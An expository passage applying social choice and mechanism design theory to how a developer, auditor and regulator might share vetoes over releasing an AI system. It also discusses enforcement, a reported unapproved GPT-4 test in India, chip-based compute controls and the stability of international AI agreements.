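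*Constitutional implementation* distinguishes three levels of implementation. At the weak level, the procedure implements the rule and gives no coalition a power that it lacks under the rule. The "almost constitutional" level also requires the procedure and the rule to have the same winning coalitions, those that can force any outcome. Full constitutional implementation requires the procedure and the rule to have the same effectivity function. Peleg and Winter give necessary and sufficient conditions for the weak level and sufficient conditions for the other two.

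The procedure with 0 and 1 passes at the weak level because it only takes powers away. It also passes at the almost constitutional level because, both in the procedure and under the rule, only all three parties together can force any outcome. It fails at the last level because the individual vetoes are missing. A drafter who checked only that nobody had gained power, or only who could force a release, would not notice this loss.

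*Constitutional implementation of social choice correspondences* (Peleg, Peters and Storcken, 2003; journal version 2005) requires full equality. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for unanimous rules, which choose only x whenever everyone ranks x first. Its conditions for other rules are sufficient and almost necessary, provided that every outcome is the rule's only choice under some profile. The paper shows that its results apply to classes of veto rules and of scoring rules, which award points according to rank.

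However, if a unanimous rule gives vetoes to two individuals, no procedure can implement it while giving everyone the same powers as the rule does. Suppose an implementable unanimous rule chooses y although everyone prefers x. Moving x to the top of every ranking doesn't lower y relative to any other outcome, so Maskin monotonicity requires the rule to keep choosing y. But unanimity now requires it to choose only x. An implementable unanimous rule therefore never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers another, so any game form that implements it is acceptable. As shown earlier, acceptable game forms never give vetoes to two individuals. The consent rule is unanimous and gives everyone a veto, so no procedure can implement it constitutionally.

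Suppose r and h are the only outcomes and the only veto is the regulator's veto over release. The developer and the auditor together must then be unable to block release, since otherwise two separate coalitions could block the same outcome. The regulator can force a hold, and because the other two cannot block release, it can always respond to their choices in a way that produces one. Every equilibrium therefore gives the regulator its favourite outcome, and the developer and the auditor have no influence when they disagree with it.

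Majority rule between r and h has no such difficulty. With three parties it satisfies the no-veto-power condition, so Maskin's procedure implements it. To force a release, the developer and the auditor both submit a list on which only the regulator objects. The rule then selects r, and the regulator can't get h by dissenting, because the list implies that it prefers h. As under majority rule, any two parties can force either outcome this way, and no single party can force anything. A committee willing to outvote its members can therefore have both the powers and the decisions it wants, at least when there are only two outcomes.

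### Reporting only one's own preferences

In Maskin's procedure, parties describe one another's preferences and submit numbers, which would look strange in a release decision. Mukherjee and Peters (2022), in *Self-implementation of social choice correspondences in Nash equilibrium*, study procedures in which each party reports only its own ranking, honestly or not, and the outcome is always one that the rule permits for the reported rankings. They consider unanimous rules that treat all parties alike, and call a rule self-implementable if such a procedure implements it.

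The procedure with 0 and 1 doesn't qualify. If we relabeled 0 as "I prefer release" and 1 as "I prefer a hold", the procedure would release the system when all three reported preferring a hold.

Mukherjee and Peters prove that every self-implementable rule must permit each party's favourite outcome. This rules out any veto, because if the developer ranks r first, the rule must permit r however the auditor and the regulator rank it. No self-implementable rule exists for two parties, and with two outcomes, none exists for three, four or six parties either.

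Exactly one procedure works for five parties choosing between release (r) and hold (h). If all five report the same preference, they get that outcome, and otherwise the minority wins. Suppose everyone prefers release but three report r and two report h, so the result is a hold. Any of the three can switch its report to h, which leaves r in the minority and produces a release. A hold that nobody wants is never stable, but a regulator would probably struggle to explain this procedure to the public.

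The game form also adds powers. Four parties can guarantee r, whatever the fifth reports, by having one of them report r and the other three report h. The rule itself gives those four no such power, because it permits both outcomes whenever anyone disagrees.

### Permitted moves between outcomes

In *Implementation via rights structures*, Koray and Yildiz (2018) start from the distribution of power and replace simultaneous choices with permitted moves. A rights structure has a set of states, an outcome for each state, and a list of which coalitions may move from one state to another. A state is an equilibrium if no coalition has a permitted move that would make all its members better off.

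Rights to move between two states, "release" and "hold", can implement the consent rule while keeping the vetoes. Any party may move from release to hold, but moving from hold to release requires all three parties. If everyone prefers release, hold isn't stable because the three will leave it together. If any party prefers hold, it will move from release to hold, and the others can't move back without its agreement.

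When each outcome is a single state, as here, the structure is called a code of rights. In *Do coalitions matter in designing institutions?* (2020), Korpela, Lombardi and Vartiainen show that codes that allow moves only by individuals can implement fewer rules. Majority rule is their example of a rule that such codes cannot implement, and the consent rule is another. To reach release when everyone prefers it, some individual would need the right to move from hold to release, but that individual would also use the right when another party objected.

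Koray and Yildiz prove that if a rights structure can implement a rule, then one in which only individuals move can also implement it, given more states. For the consent rule, we can divide the hold into three states, "held by the developer", "held by the auditor" and "held by the regulator". From release, any party may move to the hold in its own name, and only that party may lift it. If everyone prefers release, the party named in the hold will lift it. If the auditor alone objects, only a hold in the auditor's name is stable.

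The structure works only if no more than one party has a hold on a system at a time. Suppose the developer and the auditor could both register holds on the same system, and each could lift only its own. If both then came to prefer release, neither would gain by lifting its hold while the other's remained, so the system could again stay on hold against both parties' wishes. Requiring the second objector to wait until the first hold is lifted would prevent this without weakening anyone's veto, as long as the second objector can then register a hold before the system is deployed.

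Both structures also assume that a release can be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no party can move back to a hold. The "release" state should therefore be a provisional decision, with enough time before the actual release for any party to object.

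## What the parties must know about one another

Most of the equilibria so far assume that the parties know one another's preferences. In Maskin's procedure, each party even lists who objects to release, which it can't do honestly without knowing the others' objections. A real auditor may have little idea what the regulator thinks of a system, especially before either has finished testing it.

### Common knowledge

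The parties can know the rules more easily than they can know one another's preferences. They can write down who may do what and read the agreement together before signing it, but nobody can write down what an auditor will think of a system that doesn't exist yet.

A fact is mutual knowledge if every party knows it. It is common knowledge if every party also knows that every party knows it, every party knows that, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge, this definition is now standard, though some researchers have proposed weaker versions for situations where strict common knowledge seems impossible.

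The higher layers can affect whether a release happens. In the earlier example where signing is costly, suppose all three parties want a release and each knows this. The auditor may still suspect that the regulator won't sign because it doubts the developer's commitment. If the auditor thinks this likely enough, it won't sign either.

### Actions that are safe without knowing the others

To use a veto, a party needs to know only its own powers and which action exercises them, because that action works whatever the others want, know or do.

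Voting sincerely between two outcomes requires almost as little knowledge of the other parties. In the signature vote without signing costs, a party can't do worse by voting honestly, whatever the others do. But each party must know its own preference, which may depend on what the others have learned. A regulator might favour release only if the auditor's tests went well, so it should see the results before it votes.

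With three outcomes, reporting one's true ranking is rarely safe. Suppose the developer and the auditor each report a ranking of r, l and h. The procedure removes the outcome the auditor ranks last, then removes whichever of the other two the developer ranks lower. The auditor's true ranking, from best to worst, is h, l, r.

| Developer's ranking | Result if the auditor is honest | Result if the auditor reports l as its worst |
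|---|---|---|
| l, h, r | l | h |
| l, r, h | l | r |

An auditor that correctly believes the developer has the first ranking can lie and get its favourite outcome. If the developer instead has the second ranking, the same lie produces full release, the auditor's worst outcome.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that almost every rule for picking one outcome from the parties' reported rankings sometimes lets a party gain by misreporting. The theorem applies when any strict ranking is possible and the rule can pick at least three different outcomes. The only exceptions are dictatorships, in which one party always gets its favourite among the outcomes the rule can pick.

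Drafters can avoid the theorem if they can exclude some rankings. For example, under the earlier rule in which the strictest answer decides, a party that doesn't rank limited release last can tell from its own ranking alone that honesty is safe.

*Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* instead uses a voting rule that always has a strong equilibrium with the same outcome as honest voting. In the example, a developer with the ranking l, h, r would report h as its worst outcome instead of r. If the auditor then reported l as its worst, the result would be r, so the auditor no longer gains by lying. If the rankings are known, this works well and the parties no longer have to worry about manipulation. But they have to know much more about each other, since the developer needs the auditor's ranking to work out what to report.

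### Matching expectations

If every party correctly predicts what the others will do and chooses its best response, the result is a Nash equilibrium by definition. It is less obvious how the parties would come to predict correctly.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, give sufficient conditions for equilibrium in terms of what the parties know and believe. They call a party's beliefs about the others' actions its conjectures, and use these to interpret equilibria in which parties randomise. A one-half probability that the regulator signs can describe the other parties' uncertainty about its choice, so the regulator doesn't have to toss a coin.

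With two parties, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if three things are mutual knowledge:

- each party's payoffs;
- the fact that each party is rational, meaning that it does what is best for it given its beliefs;
- the conjectures themselves.

With three or more parties, payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge. The parties must also have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. The extra conditions are needed because the developer and the auditor now both have a conjecture about the regulator. These two conjectures must agree in an equilibrium, and the two-party conditions do not ensure that they do.

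These conditions are hard to meet in the matching-choices procedure, in which three parties each choose 0 or 1 and the system is released only if all the choices match. Suppose all three want a release but have no shared expectation about which number to choose. If each is equally likely to choose either number, their choices match only one time in four.

The parties could agree beforehand that everyone who wants a release chooses 0. But they also need a plan for objectors, and no plan works if objectors keep their views private. A party that objects alone has to choose 1 to stop the release, and since no objector can tell whether it is alone, each must plan to choose 1 whenever it objects. If all three object, they all choose 1, their choices match, and the procedure releases a system that nobody wanted released. An objector therefore has to know who else objects, which it never needs to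 know in the signature vote.

### Plans that nobody regrets

The parties would need to know much less about one another if their plans formed an ex post equilibrium. Each party would then act only on its own preferences, and would not want to change its action even after learning everyone's true preferences. In the signature vote, the parties' plans form such an equilibrium if each signs exactly when it prefers release.

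Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen (2015) worked out which tables of powers have a procedure with an ex post equilibrium for all preferences. They assume that each party's preferences depend only on its own information, so their result doesn't cover a regulator that would change its mind after seeing the auditor's tests.

With n parties, the condition is that some coalition of n − 1 parties is effective for a set C, and every other coalition of n − 1 parties is effective for each single outcome in C. The party left out of the first coalition can then pick its favourite outcome in C. It can't get anything outside C, because the others can confine the result to C. None of the others can change the pick alone, because the remaining n − 1 parties can still force the chosen outcome.

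In the earlier fallback, for example, the developer can pick whichever of l and h it likes better without knowing what the others want. Let C be {l, h}. The auditor and the regulator together can rule out r, and the developer can force either l or h with either partner.

The condition is stricter than the one for Nash equilibria. In the version of the three-member committee where any two members can exclude any four of the six proposals, the table has a Nash consistent representation. But no pair can force a single proposal, so no procedure for that table has an ex post equilibrium for all preferences.

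Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good result. The signature vote passes the test with C = {h}, since any two parties can force a hold, but in the corresponding equilibrium everybody refuses to sign regardless of what they want. Honest signing is a much better ex post equilibrium of the same procedure, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two equilibria.

When there are two parties and both have private preferences, the condition reduces to requiring that at least one be a "singleton player", meaning that every smallest set it can force contains just one outcome. If a release needs the signatures of both a developer and an auditor, both are singleton players, because the smallest set that each can force is {h}. In the striking procedure above, each party can rule out one outcome of three, so its smallest sets contain two outcomes and neither party is a singleton player. Every procedure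 with the same powers therefore lacks an ex post equilibrium for some preferences, so the auditor's uncertainty about whether to lie was not due to a flaw in that particular procedure.

The extra restrictions disappear if only one party's preferences are private, so every table with a Nash consistent representation then also has one with ex post equilibria. This seems like a good reason for a regulator to publish its release criteria, because if everyone also knows how the developer ranks the outcomes, only the auditor's preferences remain private.

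### Letting the procedure draw lots

Parties who can't meet such a strict standard can settle for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can on average, given its beliefs about the others. Peleg and Zamir (2014), in *Representation of constitutions under incomplete information*, assume that the table of powers is common knowledge and preferences are private. Their procedure turns the parties' reports into a lottery over outcomes. They prove that every monotonic and superadditive effectivity function has such a procedure, which gives the parties the powers the function specifies and has a Bayesian equilibrium in which the parties themselves don't have to randomise.

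Rights must be redefined when the procedure can choose a lottery over outcomes. A coalition is then effective for B if it can make sure that only outcomes in B have a positive probability. An auditor with a veto over full release can therefore reduce the probability of r to zero. The veto doesn't let the auditor control how the procedure divides the probability between l and h, so a 99 percent chance of limited release respects the veto as fully as a 99 percent chance of a hold.

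In slides on the same work, Peleg and Zamir (2012) outline the proof, which relies on the uniform core. To remove an outcome from the uniform core, a coalition must be able to force a set of outcomes that excludes it, and every member must prefer everything in the set to everything outside it. For the ordinary core, members need only prefer everything in the set to the removed outcome. The uniform core is therefore larger, and it is never empty if the table is monotonic and superadditive. When three parties decide by two-of-three approval and have the circular preferences of the Condorcet paradox, the ordinary core is empty but the uniform core contains all three outcomes.

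Suppose everyone reports a ranking and a fair draw selects an outcome from the uniform core. A coalition can use its power over a set of outcomes B by reporting that it prefers everything in B to everything else. This procedure gives coalitions the right powers, but it may have no equilibrium unless the parties randomise. It does have a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a plan for each party at random and no party gains by departing from the plan it receives.

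Peleg and Zamir use the procedure itself as the mediator. Each party reports a ranking and its "type", which covers its private information and its beliefs about the others.

1. If everyone reports being indifferent among all the outcomes, the procedure draws the plans and carries them out for the reported types.
2. If exactly one party reports a real preference, the procedure uses that report together with the plans it has drawn for the others.
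3. If two or more parties report real preferences, it ignores the plans and makes a fair draw from the uniform core for the reported rankings.

Everyone reporting indifference and their true type is then an equilibrium, because nobody gains by overriding the mediator. Any party or coalition can still exercise its rights by reporting a preference. One drawback for release decisions is that the reported rankings would not show what anyone thought of the system.

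A more serious drawback is that the procedure depends on the parties' beliefs and on how much each type values each outcome. The theorem doesn't require a common prior, so the parties' beliefs don't need to be consistent with one another, but the drafters have to know what those beliefs are. The drafters therefore need much of the knowledge that the parties would otherwise need. If an accident changes how the auditor expects the regulator to behave, the old procedure may no longer have the intended equilibrium.

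### Shirts, coins and vetoes

In Gibbard's paradox, one person wants their shirts to match and the other wants them to differ. In Peleg and Zamir's version, person 2 does not know which of two types person 1 is, though both types want a match. If both people report indifference, the procedure uses a lottery that gives each of the four shirt combinations a probability of one quarter, so the shirts match half the time.

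Under the general construction, person 1 could insist on white instead. The result would be WW or WB with equal probability, so the shirts would still match half the time. Person 2 can't improve their chances by insisting on a colour either, so both people keep control over their own shirts but have no reason to use it.

Lotteries can also produce one procedure that works whatever the parties' preferences are, at least when those preferences are known. *Nash consistent representation through lottery models* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) calls the polar condition for Nash equilibria without lotteries "quite restrictive". *Nash consistent representation of effectivity functions through lottery models* (Peleg and Peters, 2009) proves that equal-chance lotteries remove the need for it. With these lotteries, every monotonic and superadditive table has a single game form with a Nash equilibrium for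 all reasonable preferences over lotteries. "Reasonable" means only that a party likes a lottery better if probability moves from worse outcomes to better ones.

This method easily repairs the veto without a fallback, which lets any party block r but gives no party or pair control over l and h. Each party names an outcome. If all three name the same one, it happens, and otherwise a fair coin decides between l and h. The powers are unchanged, and every combination of preferences now has an equilibrium. For example, if the parties name three different outcomes, no party can prevent the coin toss by changing only its own answer. However, a coin toss may then decide whether customers get access to the system.

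Procedures of this type can also support cooperation. Peleg and Zamir's slides include a prisoner's dilemma, which we can read as two developers each choosing whether to test a model carefully or rush it out. If both are careful, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the other gets −6, and if both rush, each gets 0. When they choose independently, both rush. But a procedure can leave each developer in control of its own choice and still have an equilibrium in which both are careful. If one insists on rushing while the other files the agreed report, the procedure has both rush, so the one that insisted gets 0 instead of 2. More generally, any lottery over the outcomes can be an equilibrium result if it gives each party at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

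### Finding a lottery that everyone accepts

One can ask parties what they would accept instead of predicting how they will play. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder approves. They don't use effectivity functions, but their approval rule gives every stakeholder a veto over each proposal. An algorithm proposes lotteries over the options and asks stakeholders one at a time whether they accept. It has to find a lottery that all of them accept or establish that there is none.

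Each stakeholder gives every option a value between 0 and 1 and accepts a lottery if its average value reaches the stakeholder's own minimum. The algorithm doesn't see these numbers, only the answers. If we call the three stakeholders in one of their examples the developer, the auditor and the regulator, and the three options r, l and h, the numbers are:

| Party | Value of r | Value of l | Value of h | Minimum |
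|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Auditor | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Regulator | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single option satisfies all three parties. The auditor rejects r, the regulator rejects l, and the developer and the auditor both reject h. But all three accept a lottery that selects r with probability 0.25, l with probability 0.60 and h with probability 0.15. This lottery is worth 0.64 to the developer, 0.725 to the auditor and 0.32 to the regulator.

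Whether this is a sensible compromise depends on what the probabilities stand for. Choo and colleagues mention sending 90 percent of a service's traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10 percent to a safer one. A regulator might well accept a mixture like that, because it limits the total risk. But if a single draw decides whether to publish a model's weights, the lottery in the example gives an 85 percent chance of a release, and the regulator would reject either kind of release on its own.

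To learn what one stakeholder will accept, the algorithm first queries the stakeholder about each option separately. It then mixes an accepted option with a rejected one and narrows down the proportion at which the stakeholder's answer changes. The developer accepts r and rejects h, and its answer changes at an equal mixture of the two. It accepts a mixture of l and h only if l is certain. With three options, two such turning points determine every lottery the developer accepts.

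This takes on the order of m log(1/ε) questions for m options, where ε is the precision of the stakeholders' values and minimums (0.1 in the example). Some limit on precision is necessary. Suppose one stakeholder requires a probability of at least t for the first of two options, and another requires at least 1 − t for the second. Only one lottery satisfies both, and if t can be any real number between 0 and 1, no finite series of yes-or-no answers can always identify it.

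With n stakeholders, the algorithm doesn't need to learn everyone's limits. It proposes a lottery that satisfies the limits it has learned so far, checks it with the others, and studies a stakeholder in detail only if that stakeholder rejects the proposal. The numbers of questions, up to constant factors, are:

| Method | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Without randomisation, at most | n² + nm log(1/ε) |
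| With randomisation, on average at most | nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) · m log(1/ε) |
| Any method that is always correct, in the worst case at least | (n − k) + (k − 1) log(1/ε), where k is the smaller of n and m |

Randomisation helps most when there are many stakeholders and few options. A small group, roughly as large as the number of options, then determines the answer, and the algorithm finds that group by sampling stakeholders and giving more weight to those who reject its proposals. If someone correctly guesses an acceptable lottery, the algorithm needs only n questions to confirm it.

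If no acceptable lottery exists, the demands of some group of at most m stakeholders already conflict. The drafters can then look for safeguards that would satisfy that group. Satisfying as many stakeholders as possible instead is NP-hard, even when everyone's values are known, so probably no efficient method always finds the best answer.

All these results assume truthful answers. Choo and colleagues set aside strategic reporting and leave noisy or inconsistent answers to future work. In the example, the regulator, if truthful, would accept any lottery with at least a 12.5 percent chance of a hold. If it instead rejected everything below 20 percent, the algorithm would have to find another lottery, such as (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), which the developer and the auditor would still accept. The regulator could raise the chance of a hold to about 23 percent this way. If it asked for more, no lottery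 would satisfy everyone, so it would again need to know the others' limits to bargain well.

What the parties must know also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the system is then on hold, the regulator can get its favourite outcome, worth 1.0 to it, by rejecting every proposal, without knowing anything about the others.

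## Whether a veto can be enforced

Every procedure so far, from the signature vote to the lotteries, assumes that the prescribed outcome follows once the parties have acted. Under this assumption, the system stays on hold if the auditor refuses to sign. But a developer that has the model on its own servers could release it without the signature.

Peleg assumes that everyone acts legally. In one example, Adam must support his family in a society that forbids stealing, so stealing isn't among his possible actions, however easy it would be. The theory also leaves out illegal changes to the constitution, such as coups.

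### Legal and physical powers

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) separates the legal game, which the rules describe, from the "true game", which also includes the illegal actions people could take. Each has its own game form and therefore its own effectivity function. The legal game's function lists what coalitions are allowed to force, and the true game's function lists what they can physically force.

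Suppose the developer in the signature vote can also release the system without waiting for signatures. The outcomes are now authorised release (a), unauthorised release (u) and hold (h).

| Coalition | Smallest sets it may force | Smallest sets it can physically force |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, alone or with one other party | {h} | {h} and {u} |
| Auditor, regulator, or both | {h} | {h, u} |
| All three | {a} and {h} | {a}, {h} and {u} |

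The auditor can still make any release unauthorised by refusing to sign, but it can't physically keep the system off the market. The legal veto was supposed to guarantee a hold whatever the developer wanted. In practice, a refusal produces a hold only if the developer prefers a hold to an unauthorised release, which depends on the penalty.

If a release is worth $100 million to the developer and the chance of punishment is one half, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. A small company might go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the fine further would not deter it. Penalties also come after the release, and a fine can't undo the release of a model whose weights are already on the internet.

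The physical table can include parties that the agreement never mentions. A cloud company that hosts the model can switch it off, and an employee with a copy of the weights can publish them. Drafters can sometimes use such powers. For example, if the only copy of a model is in a data centre that can't export it without the auditor's key, the developer can no longer force u on its own, and the physical table is much closer to the legal one.

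### The reported test in India

The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft may have had the legal right to veto a deployment but no physical means of stopping it. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's review processes in 2021.

In 2024 the NZ Herald reprinted a New York Times interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. According to Kokotajlo, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

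Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board approved it. OpenAI's statement defended its safety record in general terms.

Microsoft later changed part of this account, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from the Indian outlet Madhyamam. After The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, the article reports, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation concerns which model Microsoft used, not whether it had approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, also describes a test without the joint committee's approval, and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,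 did not tell OpenAI's directors.

If these accounts are right, Microsoft could deploy the model whatever the board had decided, because it had a copy. Enforcing a veto would have required somebody to notice the test and somebody willing to penalise Microsoft for it. The test was hard to notice because, as Semafor reported, Microsoft didn't initially reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India. Penalising Microsoft would have been awkward for the board, which Microsoft had helped to set up.

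### What enforcement requires

Hurwicz disputes the claim that a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing, because the definition requires only that no party gain by switching to another legal action. When the regulator refuses to sign, the developer has no better legal action, but it may do better by releasing the system anyway.

A procedure also needs people and money to carry it out. Somebody has to collect the signatures and check that the system going on sale is the one the auditor tested. Hurwicz uses "implementation" to cover this work as well as matching equilibria to a decision rule. His example in the lecture is Social Security, which needs staff to decide who qualifies for payments and a way to collect the funds.

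Under one strict definition, enforcement succeeds if, for every illegal action, a player has a legal action that is better for them whatever the others do. Hurwicz considers this too demanding, because obeying the law may not be in a player's interest when everybody else is breaking it. A developer might be willing to wait for its auditor if its competitors also wait, but not if they release their systems without audits.

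Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, suggests using curb sets instead. A curb set gives each party a set of actions that contains all its best actions whenever it expects the others to stay within their sets. The legal actions form a curb set if everyone who expects the others to obey does best by obeying. The same game may have another curb set in which developers ignore their auditors, so the parties' expectations can determine whether the rules hold.

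### A model that assumes enforcement

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics reviews of AI research achieve little without the power to block harmful uses. They propose a veto over transfer and deployment when there is a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or a breach of international law. Decisions would be collective and open to appeal, and people from the affected communities would have binding votes.

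A toy model compares research with and without a veto. In a chain of n actors, the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the probability that each actor coordinates. With the default values of α = 0.95 and n = 6, the share is 13 percent. Each actor also chooses a level of restraint between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium level is only 0.15 because restraint gives competitors an advantage.

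Sahoo and colleagues model harm as 100(1 − Dρr), where D is the amount of ethics review, ρ the enforceable share and r the level of restraint. Even with full ethics review (D = 1), harm is 98 out of 100 when ρr = 0.02. To represent a veto, they set ρ to 1 and r to the level the veto demands. If D is still 1, a veto that demands full restraint (r = 1) reduces harm to zero.

The model includes no reason for anybody to obey the veto. If the veto were only as enforceable as the other rules in the chain, harm would still be 87, even with full restraint.

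The model's payoffs show how strong the missing enforcement would have to be. Without a veto, an actor with restraint r gets 0.8(1 − r)s + 0.3r − 0.6r², where s is its competitors' average restraint. If all its competitors show full restraint, the actor gets −0.3 by doing the same and 0.8 by showing none. The expected penalty for ignoring the veto would have to exceed the difference, 1.1.

The practical proposals are more convincing where the veto holder controls something researchers need. Funders, for example, can withhold grants, and conferences can reject papers. A university committee has less power once a researcher has published a model's weights. Sahoo and colleagues also treat nuclear inspections as a form of veto, but an inspector who reports a violation hasn't yet stopped it.

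### Guarding the guardians

Whoever imposes the penalties may take bribes or prefer to avoid a fight with a powerful company. The title of Hurwicz's lecture comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the same problem repeats without end.

Hurwicz thinks the chain can end in several ways. Some punishments need no guard, such as a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", are honest and powerful enough to keep others honest. Voters can also remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption.

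Even selfish officials may enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which helped their careers and protected them from blame.

The guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. In a deployment agreement, the auditor might watch the developer, the regulator might watch the auditor, and the developer might watch the regulator, because the developer would suffer if the regulator secretly favoured a competitor.

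Hurwicz's circle works only if being watched keeps each guard honest, but the three guards could agree to share the treasure instead. The developer, auditor and regulator could collude in the same way if they all benefited from a release whose risks fell on other people. None of them would have a reason to report the others, so enforcing the veto would require someone outside the circle, such as a court or the voters.

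### Making violations physically difficult

The AI chips discussed earlier, which run only with valid signatures, are a more ambitious version of the device in the car park. They remove some illegal actions from the true game, but Aarne and Petrie describe several ways states might get around the chips' rules.

One is secret extension, in which a state keeps using the old rules after the others have adopted new ones. Its chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but hostage-taking easier.

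Chips could instead prove to outsiders which rules they are running, but a state might falsely claim that some chips were lost in transit and use them in a secret data centre. A third remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting rules, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

A state could also cheat by delaying its own updates until the others had installed theirs. If chips can't return to old rules after an update, that state would for a while be the only one able to do what the new rules prohibit.

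Inspections are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one chip from a tampered batch of 1,000, but only a 1 percent chance if the batch had ten chips. A secret training run needs many chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the secure system. The chips may therefore be better at enforcing a limit on training than at enforcing a veto over release, which fails as soon as one copy gets out.

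A chip's security system can't prevent every violation. A state that can make its own chips could leave the system out. Misuse also often depends on what people do with a model's output, which a chip can't determine from the computation.

The chips' designers need guarding too, because they could hide a weakness in the security system. In one suggestion, which resembles Hurwicz's circle, each of two rival blocs builds the protective enclosures for the other's chips, so each has a reason to make them hard to open. This wouldn't work for the processor that checks the signatures, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips. A device could instead contain two such processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. This design prevents secret permissions, but it also gives each bloc another veto, because either could lock the device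 by making its own processor disagree.

### When breaking an agreement doesn't pay

If states can get around the chips, they also need a reason to keep an agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development and deployment, but either can secretly break the limits. If one does, the other abandons the limits once it notices, and an unrestricted race begins.

Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends with probability d in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both states. Otherwise, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q.

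That state gets W only if there is no catastrophe and it wins, so breaking the agreement is worth W(1 − d)q on average. Neither state gains by breaking it first if

W(1 − d)q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and d = 0.1 as an example, which makes the agreement stable if q is less than 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning before it broke the agreement, and they think fast detection could make such odds very unlikely.

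The table gives the highest q at which the agreement is stable for other values of W and d.

| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Always stable |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

When the limit is below one half, faster detection doesn't help, because both states would rather race on equal terms than keep the agreement. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, this happens when winning is worth more than about 2.2 times the agreement.

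The value of winning is also hard to estimate. Aarne and Petrie write that it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and close to 1 if states cared mainly about keeping what they have. They use 1.5 as a compromise, and the optimistic result depends heavily on that choice.

Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers on the risk of catastrophe, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they expect the risk to be higher in an uncoordinated race. But each government acts on its own estimate, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will find cheating more attractive.

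Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also favours stability. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth L, the condition becomes

(1 − d)(qW + (1 − q)L) < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a loss worth 0.3 lowers the limit on q from 0.74 to 0.68, and a loss worth 0.5 lowers it to 0.61.

Suspicion can undermine an agreement that meets the original condition. In this example, W = 1.5, d = 0.1 and L = 0 as before, q = 0.7, and each state has an even chance of winning if both break the agreement at once. If its partner keeps the agreement, a state gets 0.945 from breaking it and 1 from keeping it. If its partner is already cheating, the state gets 0.675 from breaking it and only 0.405 from keeping it. A state therefore does better by cheating if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that the other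 is about to cheat. If better detection reduces q to 0.6, the threshold rises to 58 percent, so detection also makes the agreement less sensitive to rumours.

Physical restrictions can even make an agreement less stable. If states only monitor one another, the victim of a violation can respond immediately, which keeps q near one half. If chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around the restrictions can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable. Such agreements could still collapse suddenly, because both states would have plenty of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

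A similar calculation determines whether a state would join an agreement. A leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. The other state could offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08.

### Punishing a coalition

Parties that make many decisions together can punish a violation by changing later decisions. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies when such punishment deters groups as well as individuals. In its first example, three people decide each month which two of them will share a room. In any pair, one person would rather share with the one left out, who would agree to switch. No pair is stable if they choose only once, but a pair can be stable if they choose every month.

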